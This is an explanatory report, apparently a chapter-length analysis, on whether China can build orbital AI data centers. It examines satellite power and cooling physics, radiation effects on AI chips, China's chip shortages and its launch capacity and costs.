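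The comparison is similar for electricity. Libra's computer is in the 10-kilowatt class, and Chenguang-1 draws at most 6 kilowatts. If each of the other 19 Star Compute satellites used one kilowatt for computing, a high estimate for the first 12, the total would be 35 kilowatts, less than a third of what the rack uses. One gigawatt, the goal of both CASC and Orbital Chenguang, would power more than 8,000 such racks.

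## How much computing can a satellite power and cool?

A satellite can run only as much computing as its solar panels can power and its radiators can cool. SpaceX's planned computing satellite, AI1, would need about 600 square meters of solar panels and 110 square meters of radiator to run roughly one rack of AI servers. These figures are physically plausible, and several thousand such satellites would add up to a gigawatt. Training large models across them would be much harder, because lasers between satellites carry far less data than the cables in a data center.

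### From sunlight to usable power

In Earth orbit, each square meter facing the sun receives about 1,361 watts of sunlight. Turyshev assumes that solar panels convert about 22% of this, or 300 watts, into electricity. He expects the power electronics to pass on 88% to 95% of that electricity, and aging panels to keep 75% to 95% of their original output. If the electronics pass on 90% and the panels keep 85%, about 230 watts per square meter reach the chips, so a 10-kilowatt computer needs about 44 square meters of panel in constant sunlight.

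A satellite that passes through Earth's shadow needs much larger panels. In an ordinary low orbit, it may have 59 minutes of sunlight followed by 36 minutes of darkness. In sunlight, the panels have to run the computer and charge the batteries for the dark period. If the batteries return 90% of the energy they take in, the panels must produce 1 + 36/(59 × 0.9), or about 1.68, times the power that the computer uses. This raises the required panel area from 44 square meters to 73.

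The batteries are also heavy. AI1's average load of 120 kilowatts would use 72 kilowatt-hours during 36 minutes of darkness. Operators can use only part of a battery's capacity if it must last tens of thousands of charging cycles. At 80 usable watt-hours per kilogram, the middle of Turyshev's range, the batteries would weigh 900 kg. The whole satellite should weigh only about 2.1 tons, judging by the 70 kilowatts per ton listed on SpaceX's *Starmind* website. The dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this battery weight because its eclipses are short and come only in certain seasons.

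### Why cold space is a poor coolant

A satellite has no air or water around it to carry its heat away, even though space is cold. The vacuum between the walls of a thermos flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason. SpaceX correctly advertises that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space," but each square meter of radiator sheds only a modest amount.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives that amount:

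P = A ε σ T⁴

- P is the heat radiated, in watts.
- A is the radiating area in square meters. A flat panel emits from its front and its back, so one square meter of panel counts as two if both faces have a clear view of space.
- ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect emitter. Turyshev uses 0.8 to 0.95 for radiators.
- σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
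- T is the temperature in kelvins, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.

At 67°C (340 K) and an emissivity of 0.9, each face of a panel emits about 680 watts per square meter. This amount depends only on the panel, not on how cold its surroundings are. Space helps with cooling because an empty sky sends almost no heat back, while the walls of a room at 20°C would send back about 380 watts per square meter.

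A radiator gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a slightly hotter one can be much smaller. Raising the temperature from 350 to 385 K cuts the area by almost a third. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chips have to be hotter than the radiator. The temperature drops a little at every step from the chip through its package, the cooling plate and the liquid to the radiator. Turyshev notes that hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner.

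Sunlight and Earth's warmth add heat to the radiator. A white panel that absorbs 20% of direct sunlight would take in 272 watts per square meter, 40% of what that face emits at 67°C. Designers therefore turn the panel's edge toward the Sun. Earth's heat is harder to avoid because Earth fills much of the sky in low orbit. At 600 km, even a panel that is edge-on to the ground absorbs around 54 watts of infrared per square meter on each face. The satellite's solar panels are also warm, and Li and colleagues warn that these panels can block the radiator's view of space.

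### Do AI1's numbers add up?

SpaceX published the first figures for AI1 in June 2026. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) lists 150 kilowatts of peak computing power, 120 kilowatts sustained and 110 square meters of liquid-cooled radiator. *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* (Kenney, 2026) adds that the solar array supplies 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, which implies an area of 600 square meters. The array therefore needs to convert only 18% of the incoming sunlight, a modest efficiency for solar cells.

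The radiator figure has two possible meanings. If 110 square meters is the size of the panels and both faces radiate, the radiating area is 220 square meters, and the panels have to reach about 340 K, or 67°C, to shed 150 kilowatts. If 110 square meters is the total for both faces, they have to reach about 404 K, or 131°C.

The first reading fits much better, because the second would put the radiator at 131°C, too hot to cool AI chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) reports that Musk wrote in January that these chips are designed to run at 370 K (97°C). Tech Times reports that the radiator emits from both faces and should shed about 1,400 watts per square meter. That rate matches 150 kilowatts spread over 110 square meters under either reading, so it doesn't help choose between them.

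With Earth's infrared included, the radiator would run at about 73°C at peak load and 56°C at average load. At the peak, that leaves 24 degrees for all the temperature drops between chip and panel, which is tight but possible. Turyshev's more cautious example uses 2,500 square meters of radiating surface per megawatt of computing, to allow for blocked views and more absorbed heat. At that ratio, AI1 would need about 190 square meters of two-sided panel for its peak load, rather than 110.

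SpaceX has since enlarged the design. The table combines the June figures with those from Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* and Jin's *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026). The temperatures exclude heat from Earth and assume that both faces radiate the solar array's full power.

| Figures from | Solar array | Average computing | Radiator panels | Radiator temperature |
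|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 150 kW | 120 kW | 110 m² | 67°C |
| After the August earnings call | 210 kW | up to 175 kW | about 158 m² | 65°C |
| October 2026 | over 250 kW | 160–210 kW | not reported | unknown |

The radiator grew in step with the solar array, so the temperature barely changed, which is another sign that the 67°C reading is right. The larger array also leaves about 35 kilowatts beyond the average computing load for pumps, lasers and steering. In the June design, the computer at peak load would have used the array's entire output, so any other equipment would have had to run on batteries.

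On December 1, Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin system that it had redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

AI1's promised weight is harder to believe than its cooling. SpaceX promises 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kg per kilowatt, while Turyshev expects 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. Even at the best power-to-weight ratio in Turyshev's range, a 150-kilowatt solar array would weigh 0.9 tons. With a few hundred kilograms of radiator, that leaves about a ton of the promised weight for the servers, frame, engines and lasers.

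### From 10 kilowatts to a gigawatt

The same formulas give a rough size for the 10-kilowatt cooling system that ADA Space launched in October. At AI1's radiator temperature of 67°C, the system would need 7.3 square meters of two-sided panel, or 8 if Earth's infrared radiation is included. At 20°C, it would need more than 13. The computer would also need 40 square meters of solar panels at AI1's 250 watts per square meter, and considerably more in an orbit that regularly passes through Earth's shadow.

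ADA Space has not published the radiator's area or temperature, so outsiders can't tell how close the system came to AI1's performance. The difference could be large. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes small computing nodes that each shed 2 kilowatts from a 2-by-3-meter panel. That is 333 watts per square meter of panel, about a quarter of what AI1's radiator must shed over the same area.

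A gigawatt would take about 6,700 satellites with AI1's original peak power and 0.73 square kilometers of radiator panel. The average power of 120 kilowatts is a fairer basis for this estimate because a data center runs day and night. Turyshev's example again gives higher figures.

| Basis for one gigawatt | Satellites | Solar panels | Two-sided radiator panels | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
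| AI1 (June), 150 kW peak | 6,700 | 4.0 km² | 0.73 km² | 14,000 tons |
| AI1 (June), 120 kW average | 8,300 | 5.0 km² | 0.92 km² | 18,000 tons |
| Turyshev, 100 kW each | 10,000 | 5.6 km² | 1.25 km² | 34,000–59,000 tons |

The solar panels are 4.5 to 5.5 times as large as the radiators in all three cases. Heat alone therefore does not rule out a gigawatt in orbit, contrary to what some critics suggest. But every satellite still needs a large, light radiator that works for years without repair.

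### Pumps, leaks and punctures

Small satellites can conduct their heat to a radiator through metal. At AI1's size, the heat has to travel many meters, so SpaceX plans to pump a liquid through cooling plates on the chips and then through tubes in the radiator. Removing 150 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 degrees would take a flow of 3.6 liters per second. But water can freeze when the computer is off, and TechSpot considers ammonia more likely. The tether design uses water, partly because water also shields the chips from radiation, and relies on constant sunlight to keep the water from freezing.

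The pumps use about 1.4 kilowatts, or 1% of the load, if the pressure drops by two bar around the loop and the pumps are 50% efficient. SpaceX's claim that it can cut the power used for cooling by a factor of ten is therefore plausible. Pumping faster would keep the chips cooler, but doubling the flow through the same pipes takes roughly eight times the power. A liquid that boils at the chips and condenses in the radiator carries more heat per liter, but Turyshev warns that such systems are more complex and harder to manage when something fails.

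Van Berkel, although skeptical about orbital data centers, thinks that even 100 kilowatts might not need pumps. He bases this on the Starlink V2 mini satellite, which he models without a liquid loop. At an assumed 40 kilowatts and 370 K, the satellite would need 19 square meters of two-sided radiator, but in photographs, the real radiators look two to three times smaller. The satellite may produce less heat than he assumes, since Google's engineers estimate its power at 28 kilowatts. SpaceX knows its own satellites best, and it chose pumped loops for AI1, which suggests that metal alone is not enough at that scale.

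A liquid loop can leak, and in orbit nobody can refill it. Tiny meteoroids and bits of debris hit satellites at several kilometers per second and can pierce a tube. If punctures happen at random, the chance of having none is exp(−φAt), where φ is the number of punctures per square meter per year, A the exposed area and t the time in years. If there were one puncture a year for every 1,000 square meters, a 110-square-meter radiator would have a 58% chance of surviving five years intact, and a single 2,500-square-meter radiator would have a chance of about four in a million.

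Engineers divide radiators into sections that valves can shut off. AI1 has redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. If AI1 lost a quarter of its radiator, it could stay at 67°C by cutting its peak load from 150 to about 112 kilowatts. At full load, the remaining panels would reach 92°C, probably too hot for the chips.

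*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes cooling chips without pumps or liquid. Its satellite would consist of thousands of panels, each one to four square meters, with solar cells on one side and a few chips on the other. Heat would only have to spread across a single panel, and a meteoroid would damage one panel instead of draining a coolant loop. But the chips would exchange data more slowly because they would no longer sit close together in a rack.

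### Why inference is easier to split than training

The fastest connections in a data center are inside the rack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a speed of 1,800 gigabytes (14.4 terabits) per second for one Nvidia B200 chip. A Starlink laser carries up to 100 gigabits per second, less than a hundredth as much, and all the chips on a satellite must share a few lasers.

A model that fits on one satellite avoids this problem. Stored as 8-bit numbers, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a 72-chip rack like AI1's. The lasers then carry only questions and answers. Van Berkel calls this kind of inference promising. A 10-kilowatt satellite has power for only about six such chips, so it has to run smaller models or share the work with its neighbors.

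In *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) calculate only what two ways of sharing inference among satellites would require of the communication links. They assume that each satellite can power and cool a full rack.

In the first method, one satellite processes the user's prompt and another generates the reply. The first sends the second its intermediate results, called the KV cache. For an 8,000-token prompt, the cache is about 3 gigabytes for the example model. Sending it takes a quarter of a second at 100 gigabits per second and about 0.03 seconds at 800. This happens only once per request, so even a distance of 1,000 km adds only 3.3 milliseconds.

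The second method splits the model itself. Modern language models alternate between attention layers, which relate tokens to each other, and groups of "experts," which process the result. If the two are on different satellites, data has to go back and forth at every layer for every token. For a model with 94 layers, a distance of 100 km adds 63 milliseconds per token and limits each user to about 16 tokens a second. To reach 100 tokens a second with little delay, the satellites have to fly within one to three kilometers of each other, even with 800-gigabit links.

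The delay in reaching users is a smaller problem. Users at local noon or midnight are the farthest from a dawn-dusk orbit, and Troch and colleagues estimate that a signal's round trip to them takes about 80 milliseconds through relay satellites in low orbit. That is fine for a chat, but the delay adds up if an AI agent in orbit has to use tools on the ground many times in a row.

For training, van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a data center with 8,000 satellites of similar power, arranged in a grid a few hundred meters apart. The comparison is based on how much data can cross from one half of each network to the other per second.

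For a trillion-parameter model, van Berkel assumes that each training step covers a million tokens and sends about 12 terabytes across the middle. The chips take about 3 milliseconds to compute one step if they run at half their rated speed. The table shows how long sending that data would take.

| Network | Capacity across the middle | Time to exchange 12 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Cables in a data center | 28,800 terabytes/s | 0.4 milliseconds |
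| Satellites in a cube, 100-gigabit lasers | 10 terabytes/s | 1.2 seconds |
| Satellites in a flat grid, 100-gigabit lasers | 2.25 terabytes/s | 5.3 seconds |
| Satellites in a cube, 10-terabit lasers | 1,000 terabytes/s | 12 milliseconds |

With today's lasers, the satellites would spend more than 99% of their time waiting. Van Berkel concludes that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, and that even a ten-year timeline for making it competitive looks optimistic.

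That conclusion depends heavily on using a million tokens per step. Developers of large models often use bigger steps, which take longer to compute but don't increase the amount of data to exchange. With 16 million tokens, computing would take 48 milliseconds and the exchange would still take 1.2 seconds, so training in orbit would be about 25 times slower. With the 10-terabit lasers that Google hopes for, the exchange would no longer take up most of each step. Van Berkel objects that messages would still have to pass through many satellites, and that keeping tens of thousands of laser beams on target would be very difficult.

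Software could also reduce the traffic. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. The first tests used small models, so they are weak evidence that the method would work for a model with a trillion parameters.

Orbital Chenguang's plan to dock satellites into large data centers could solve the network problem more simply, because docked satellites can use cables. But docking would make cooling harder. Radiators that face each other absorb each other's heat, so the builders would have to spread them out or place them edge to edge, which would require longer pipes and create more places for leaks.

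## Can China make the chips?

China can make AI chips that work in orbit, and some of its satellites already carry them. But it can't yet make enough efficient ones to fill a gigawatt data center. Orbital Chenguang plans to use about a million processor cards per gigawatt, while Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make around 1.5 million chips in all of 2026. Radiation is probably the smaller problem, because ordinary chips can survive for years in low orbit if engineers plan for the resulting errors.

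### What radiation does to a chip

Fast particles, mostly protons, pass through a satellite all the time. Some come from the Sun and some from outside the solar system, and Earth's magnetic field traps many in belts around the planet.

Some radiation damage builds up slowly. Transistors contain thin insulating layers, and passing particles leave electric charge in them. This charge shifts the voltage at which a transistor switches and lets current leak through when it should be off, until the chip fails. Engineers call the accumulated radiation the total dose and measure it in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram.

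A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1. This does no lasting harm to the chip, but it can spoil a calculation. In a language model, a flip in the last digit of one parameter changes almost nothing, while a flip in the exponent can make the number billions of times larger. A flip in the control circuits can freeze the chip until it restarts.

The most dangerous effect is latch-up. Ordinary chips contain unintended paths between the power supply and ground, which normally carry no current. A particle can switch one on, and it then stays on. The resulting current can burn out the circuit unless a safety switch cuts the power in time.

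### What protection costs

| Defense | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened chip design | Resists all three effects with special layouts and insulating layers | Lower speed, more power, years of extra work |
| Shielding | Stops electrons and slower protons | 27 kg per square meter for 10 mm of aluminum |
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs a flipped bit | Typically 8 extra bits for every 64 |
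| Running a job twice | Reveals a wrong result | Twice the computing |
| Running a job three times | Outvotes a wrong result | Three times the computing |
| Latch-up switch | Cuts the power before the chip burns out | A restart and some lost work |

Hardened chips are reliable but slow. The RAD750, an American processor that has steered Mars rovers, runs at 118 megahertz, according to Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post, while a modern phone chip runs at several thousand. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports that NASA is testing a hardened successor, meant for spacecraft that must survive deep space, with up to 100 times the computing power of today's space computers. Van Berkel rules out hardened chips for orbital data centers because they cost too much and are several generations behind.

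In *星上AI芯片的生意经* (老谭, 2026), a Chinese commentator says a space-grade AI chip costs 4,000 times as much as a consumer chip with the same computing power. He explains that hardening a chip for space takes three to five times as many transistors and three to five years of design. The price looks exaggerated, because he puts it at $200,000 or more per chip but also estimates that a simple satellite carries only $50,000 to $100,000 worth of AI chips.

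A box the size of a server rack has about 9 square meters of surface, so shielding it with 10 mm of aluminum would add around 250 kg, an eighth of the expected weight of SpaceX's AI1 satellite. The satellite's frame and cooling plates can provide some of that protection. Faster protons would still get through, since those with an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV) can cross about 18 mm of aluminum.

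Engineers can save weight and power by protecting only the most critical functions. Li and colleagues suggest using hardened parts for those functions and commercial chips for the heavy computing, with checks on the results. A small hardened computer could monitor fast AI chips and restart them when they fail. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Space-based Computing Chips*, also see commercial chips as a major trend, though they note that every kind of redundancy adds hardware and reduces speed.

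### What did Google's test find?

In November 2025, Google published the first radiation test of a modern data center AI chip, as part of its orbital computing project, Suncatcher. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed a server with Google's Trillium chip in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. During the test, the chip ran at full power on programs that included memory tests, heavy arithmetic and a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots.

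The engineers expect a chip in a dawn-dusk orbit, shielded by the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum, to absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads in a five-year mission. In testing, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor, was the first part to falter, at 2,000 rads, or 2.7 times the five-year dose. One chip kept passing the other tests up to 15,000 rads, 20 times the five-year dose, when the experiment ended.

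Flipped bits are more of a problem than slow damage. The table converts the measured error rates into errors per year in orbit.

| Type of error | Average dose per error | Errors per chip per year | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result without a warning | about 17 rads | 9 | One every 6 minutes |
| Memory error that the chip can't correct | 44 rads | 3.4 | One every 15 minutes |
| Chip crash | 5,000 rads | 0.03 | One every 29 hours |

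These rates are acceptable for a chatbot. If a chip gave one answer per second, radiation would make about one in three million wrong, and language models make far more mistakes than that on their own. A satellite that detects forest fires could also run its model a second time before sending an alert.

Training is more vulnerable because chips constantly share results, and one bad number can spread to all of them. The usual remedy is to save the model regularly and return to the last good copy after an error. If errors force 10,000 chips to go back to a saved copy every 15 minutes, and each save takes 10 seconds, the best schedule is to save about every 2.3 minutes. That still wastes about 15% of the computing time, not counting restarts. Silent errors are harder to handle because the software must first detect them. Google's engineers say their effect on training needs more study.

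The results are encouraging for commercial chips in general, but they don't guarantee that a Chinese chip would do as well. A chip made with another factory's process or another type of memory could fail sooner. The test also used only protons. Heavier particles are rarer in orbit but more likely to cause latch-up, which the paper does not discuss. The dose also depends on the orbit. Google assumed 650 km, while Orbital Chenguang plans to fly at 700 to 800 km, where the radiation belts are stronger.

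Newer evidence comes from chips already in orbit. 老谭 (2026), in *中国星上AI芯片，必须走自己的路*, reports that one of Google's AI chips ran for 200 days on a satellite of the American company Loft Orbital. The Hangzhou company 地卫二 says its chips had spent more than 1,760 days (nearly five years) in orbit by March 30, 2026, according to 傅 and 倪 (2026), in *全球首个！可重构芯片太空智能体发布*. But neither account gives an error rate, and the survival of a small chip is weak evidence that a large data center chip with HBM would survive.

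### What Chinese satellites carry

China makes most of the hardened chips it needs for its spacecraft, although MERICS considers them less advanced than leading Western firms' chips. For AI, Chinese satellites often use commercial or industrial chips with added protection. Chenguang-1 carries a commercial server, and one of the Three-Body satellites from July has a graphics processor (GPU) from MetaX. The Beijing startup Zhongke Tiansuan protects its industrial-grade chips with spare components, error correction and automatic recovery, according to Xinhua.

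China also tests chips on its space station, Tiangong, which can expose more than 100 processors to space conditions at once. Chen reported that more than 20 chips made with 28- to 16-nanometer processes had passed. The nanometer figures are labels for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors in the same area.

Han Yinhe, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute, said in Global Times' *“太空AI”，中国多个团队取得关键突破* (2025) that the institute had built a 100-TOPS satellite computer from domestic core components in 2023. The institute next planned a satellite with several Chinese GPUs for 2026.

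The ratings of two recent satellites are surprisingly high for Chinese chips. Chenguang-1's eight cards would each have to perform about 3 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about 50% more than Huawei's newest AI chip. Libra's 32 petaFLOPS on about 10 kilowatts would make it as energy-efficient as Nvidia's GB200 rack. The satellites may carry foreign chips, or their ratings may be peaks that they can't sustain in orbit.

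In September, the launch company CAS Space put another computing satellite, S·AIDC-1, into orbit (Yicai Global, *China’s CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space*, 2026). It is probably the satellite that Uko's *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite* (2026) calls "Supercomputing-1." Uko expects it to cut the processing time for Earth-observation data from hours to minutes, but calls it "a far cry from an orbital data center."

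### Has anyone made a space-native chip?

A "space-native" chip of the kind the Center plans could have hardened control circuits, error correction throughout its memory and built-in protection against latch-up. It could leave most of its arithmetic circuits unhardened to save power.

The Beijing company TsingMicro has a chip with some of these features. 傅 and 倪 report that it can rearrange its internal connections to avoid errors caused by radiation or to switch to a new task. TsingMicro and its partners planned to send it into orbit by the end of 2026 and called this a world first. But reconfigurable chips known as FPGAs have flown in space for years, so the main novelty is adding powerful AI computing. Reconfiguration also doesn't prevent every radiation error, since a particle can flip a bit in the memory that stores the connections.

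Zhongke Tiansuan has a larger plan and hopes to have 10,000 Chinese-made GPUs in orbit by 2030, according to Caixin's *Chinese Data-Centers-in-Space Firm Raises Fresh Funds* (2026). It planned to test its Aurora 5000 computers in orbit in 2026, with Chinese GPUs meant to rival Nvidia's H100. The 2030 plan also calls for a solar array of more than 100 megawatts. That is more than 10 kilowatts per GPU, over ten times what an H100 uses, so the array is either much too large or meant for later expansion.

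None of these announcements shows that a Beijing team has sent a finished design for a new AI chip made for space to a factory for its first production run. TsingMicro already mass-produces reconfigurable chips for use on the ground, and its announcement is about sending that technology into space. Fudan University's *China's radiation-tolerant 2D system could revolutionize space electronics* (2026) describes a more radical approach that uses electronics one atom thick, which have very little material for radiation particles to disturb. The university has tested them in orbit, but they are still at the research stage.

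### Too few chips on the ground

American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. As a result, SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) concludes that SMIC probably won't get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process this decade.

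Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei makes 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia makes 5.9 million newer, faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and the real difference is probably larger because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

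High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest bottleneck, and it was the first part to show problems in Google's radiation test. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead, and many of the others depend on foreign HBM that was stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 chips. CXMT, which makes most of it, is a founder of Beijing's E-Town institute and could help develop memory for space, but any HBM it provides for satellites would reduce the supply for data centers on the ground.

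Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's system puts 72 in one rack. Fast cables can connect Huawei's racks inside a building, but in orbit the racks would have to be split among several satellites, and the laser links between them would be a bottleneck.

### Why efficiency matters more in orbit

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

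On the ground, wasted electricity is a modest expense compared with the chips. If a rack used 240 kilowatts instead of 120 for the same work, the extra electricity would cost about $84,000 a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. The 72 Nvidia chips in a rack cost $2.9 million, assuming Epoch AI's figure of $40,000 each.

The satellite needs solar panels to supply every extra watt and radiators to shed the resulting heat. With AI1's panels and radiators, the extra 120 kilowatts would take 480 square meters of solar panel and 88 square meters of radiator. The satellite would weigh four to seven tons more, at Turyshev's 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. Running jobs twice to catch errors would also raise the power needed.

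Huawei would have trouble matching AI1 within these limits. Equaling Nvidia's GB200 rack, rated at 360 petaFLOPS, would take about 360 of Huawei's best chips. On 120 kilowatts, each chip could use only 333 watts, including its share of the cables and other electronics. An H100 uses up to 700 watts but has twice the computing power of one of these chips, so Huawei's chips would have to be more efficient than the H100.

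Computers spend much of their energy moving data between memory and processor, and different chip designs could reduce this waste. *Space-CIM* (2026) proposes satellite chips that do calculations inside the memory.

### Could older chips be an advantage?

老谭 argues that China should make hardened chips with 28-nanometer and older processes. Chinese factories are good at these processes, which don't require the machines that export controls keep out of the country. This would let China build its own supply of space chips regardless of American policy.

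The argument is strong on supply but weaker on radiation. Zhang Yushuo reported that Zhang Yalin, a founder of the Chinese AI chipmaker Enflame, said at a roundtable hosted by the news outlet Yicai that newer processes tend to be more vulnerable. But Google's engineers write that sensitivity to radiation historically fell with newer processes, until around 5 nanometers. Both can be right, depending on what is compared. A smaller memory cell flips more easily when a particle hits it but is hit less often, and a newer chip has many more cells. Older chips also have thicker insulating layers, which can trap more charge. Good hardening therefore matters more than the age of the process.

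Older chips also use several times as much energy for the same calculation, so they need more solar panels and radiators. That is acceptable for a satellite that analyzes its own images, but it would be a serious handicap for a data center that has to compete with those on the ground.

### Would scarce chips go to orbit?

Satellites that process their own data need so few chips that the shortage hardly affects them. The full Three-Body plan of 1,000 satellites and 1,000 POPS would need about 1,000 of Huawei's best chips if the target counts 8-bit operations. Zhongke Tiansuan's 10,000 GPUs would equal less than 1% of Huawei's production in 2026.

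For a gigawatt, however, Orbital Chenguang would need a million cards, equal to two-thirds of that production, plus spares. On the ground, owners could use the same chips without waiting for a rocket, and could repair them or sell them later.

American companies struggle to find enough electricity for their chips, which gives them a reason to look to orbit. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips, and an orbital data center would save electricity but still need chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecasts that the shortage will get worse as demand grows. It calculates that if the United States allowed the export of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Using those chips on the ground would still be cheaper than using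 them in orbit.

The government could still reserve chips for use in orbit, for military or industrial reasons. Lu Jianhua of Tsinghua University said in 杨洁 (2026), *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴*, that China should solve its problems with space AI chips and fast networks instead of simply adding satellites.

China's chip supply should improve before Orbital Chenguang needs its million cards in the 2030s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. CASC has less time because it wants its gigawatt by 2030, when Huawei's chips will probably still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

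## Can China launch enough satellites, and at what cost?

China can launch the small computing networks that its companies plan for this decade, but not a gigawatt data center. Two Long March 12 rockets could carry the satellites for the 200 kilowatts that Orbital Chenguang wants in orbit by the end of 2027. If satellites weigh what Turyshev expects, a gigawatt would need at least 5,700 of these rockets, and China launches fewer than 100 rockets of all kinds a year. Computing in orbit would also cost almost nine times as much as on the ground, even at the launch price that Chinese companies hope to reach next. Building the satellites would account for more than half of the cost in orbit.

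### How much does China launch?

China launched 80 rockets to orbit between January and November 9, 2026, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *我国加速低轨卫星互联网组网* (2026), and nearly a third carried satellites for internet networks. At least two more had flown by December 1, when a Lijian-1 lifted off from the sea near Guangdong, as Xinhua's *China launches new satellite group* (2026) reported.

Launch growth slowed during 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China Prepares Massive Rocket Launch Surge as Commercial Space Sector Accelerates* (2026) gives 44 launches and 223 satellites for the first half, with launches up 26% on a year earlier. Launches reached 70 by the end of September, up 19%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026). The site calls all 70 commercial, but the number fits the national total for all launches. China launched a little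 over 90 rockets in 2025, and at the pace of the first ten months it would launch about 93 in 2026.

For a data center, the total mass launched matters more than the number of launches. The Long March 12 can lift at least 12 tons to low Earth orbit, but only 6 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit at 700 km, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Launches 27 Internet Satellites as National Megaconstellation Reaches Polar Milestones* (2026). If all 93 rockets were Long March 12s, they could carry about 560 tons a year to that orbit. This estimate is generous because many Chinese rockets are much smaller. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center would take 61 to 106 years to launch if it weighed 34,000 to 59,000 tons, as Turyshev estimates. At the 14 kg per kilowatt that SpaceX promises, it would still take 25 years.

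SpaceX repeatedly uses one rocket design, the Falcon 9, which it launched about 165 times in 2025. A typical flight with Starlink satellites carries around 17 tons. China used six different rockets for its six launches in six days in September, according to *Kinetica-1 successfully launches 9 satellites* (Deng, 2026). Variety helps if one model fails, but it makes mass production harder.

Launch pads are another limit. The Economic Observer's *中国“星链”走到商用前夜* (2026) reports that the main commercial pads commonly handle two launches a month each and may reach three in 2027. They are almost fully booked for 2026 and 2027, so new customers have to wait until 2028. Some newly built pads stood idle in 2026 because the rockets meant for them weren't ready.

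An analyst quoted by the newspaper expects China to launch 400 to 500 satellites in 2026 and 800 to 1,000 in 2027. ADA Space wants about 1,000 computing satellites in orbit before 2030 and has 20, so it would need to launch more than 300 a year. That is possible if the forecast is right, but ADA Space would then account for about a third of the satellites China launches.

### Can Chinese rockets fly more than once?

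Chinese engineers recovered the first stage of an orbital rocket for the first time on July 10, 2026. The first stage, or booster, contains most of a rocket's engines and is its most expensive part. The Long March 10B's booster came down upright about six minutes after separating from the second stage, and a net on a platform at sea caught it more than 300 km from the launch site, according to Global Times' *China enters rocket recovery era* (2026). It was the rocket's first flight and the first time anyone had caught a booster in a net, which removes the need for heavy landing legs. Billings (2026), in *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, sees the flawless recovery as an example of China outdoing its Western competitors.

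LandSpace followed on August 19 with the Zhuque-3, a stainless-steel rocket that burns methane. Its booster landed on four legs in the Gobi Desert, China's first such landing on the ground, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). A fire after touchdown apparently weakened one leg, and the booster fell over (Space Daily, *China’s LandSpace stuck the landing on 19 August*, 2026). On the rocket's first flight, in December 2025, the booster had crashed.

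The Long March 12 family has two reusable versions, and neither recovered its booster on its debut. The 12A reached orbit in December 2025 but lost its booster during the landing attempt. The 12B first flew on June 1, 2026, carrying paying customers' satellites for the Qianfan internet network. Space Daily's *In June 2026, China rolled its brand-new Long March 12B* (2026) reports that the rocket's makers didn't try to land the booster. This made sense for Qianfan, which needed the satellites more than a landing test.

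Recovering a booster saves money only once it flies again. None of these accounts describes a second flight by a recovered Chinese booster. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and first reused one 15 months later. At the same speed, China would refly a booster in late 2027, though its engineers have the advantage of knowing the method works.

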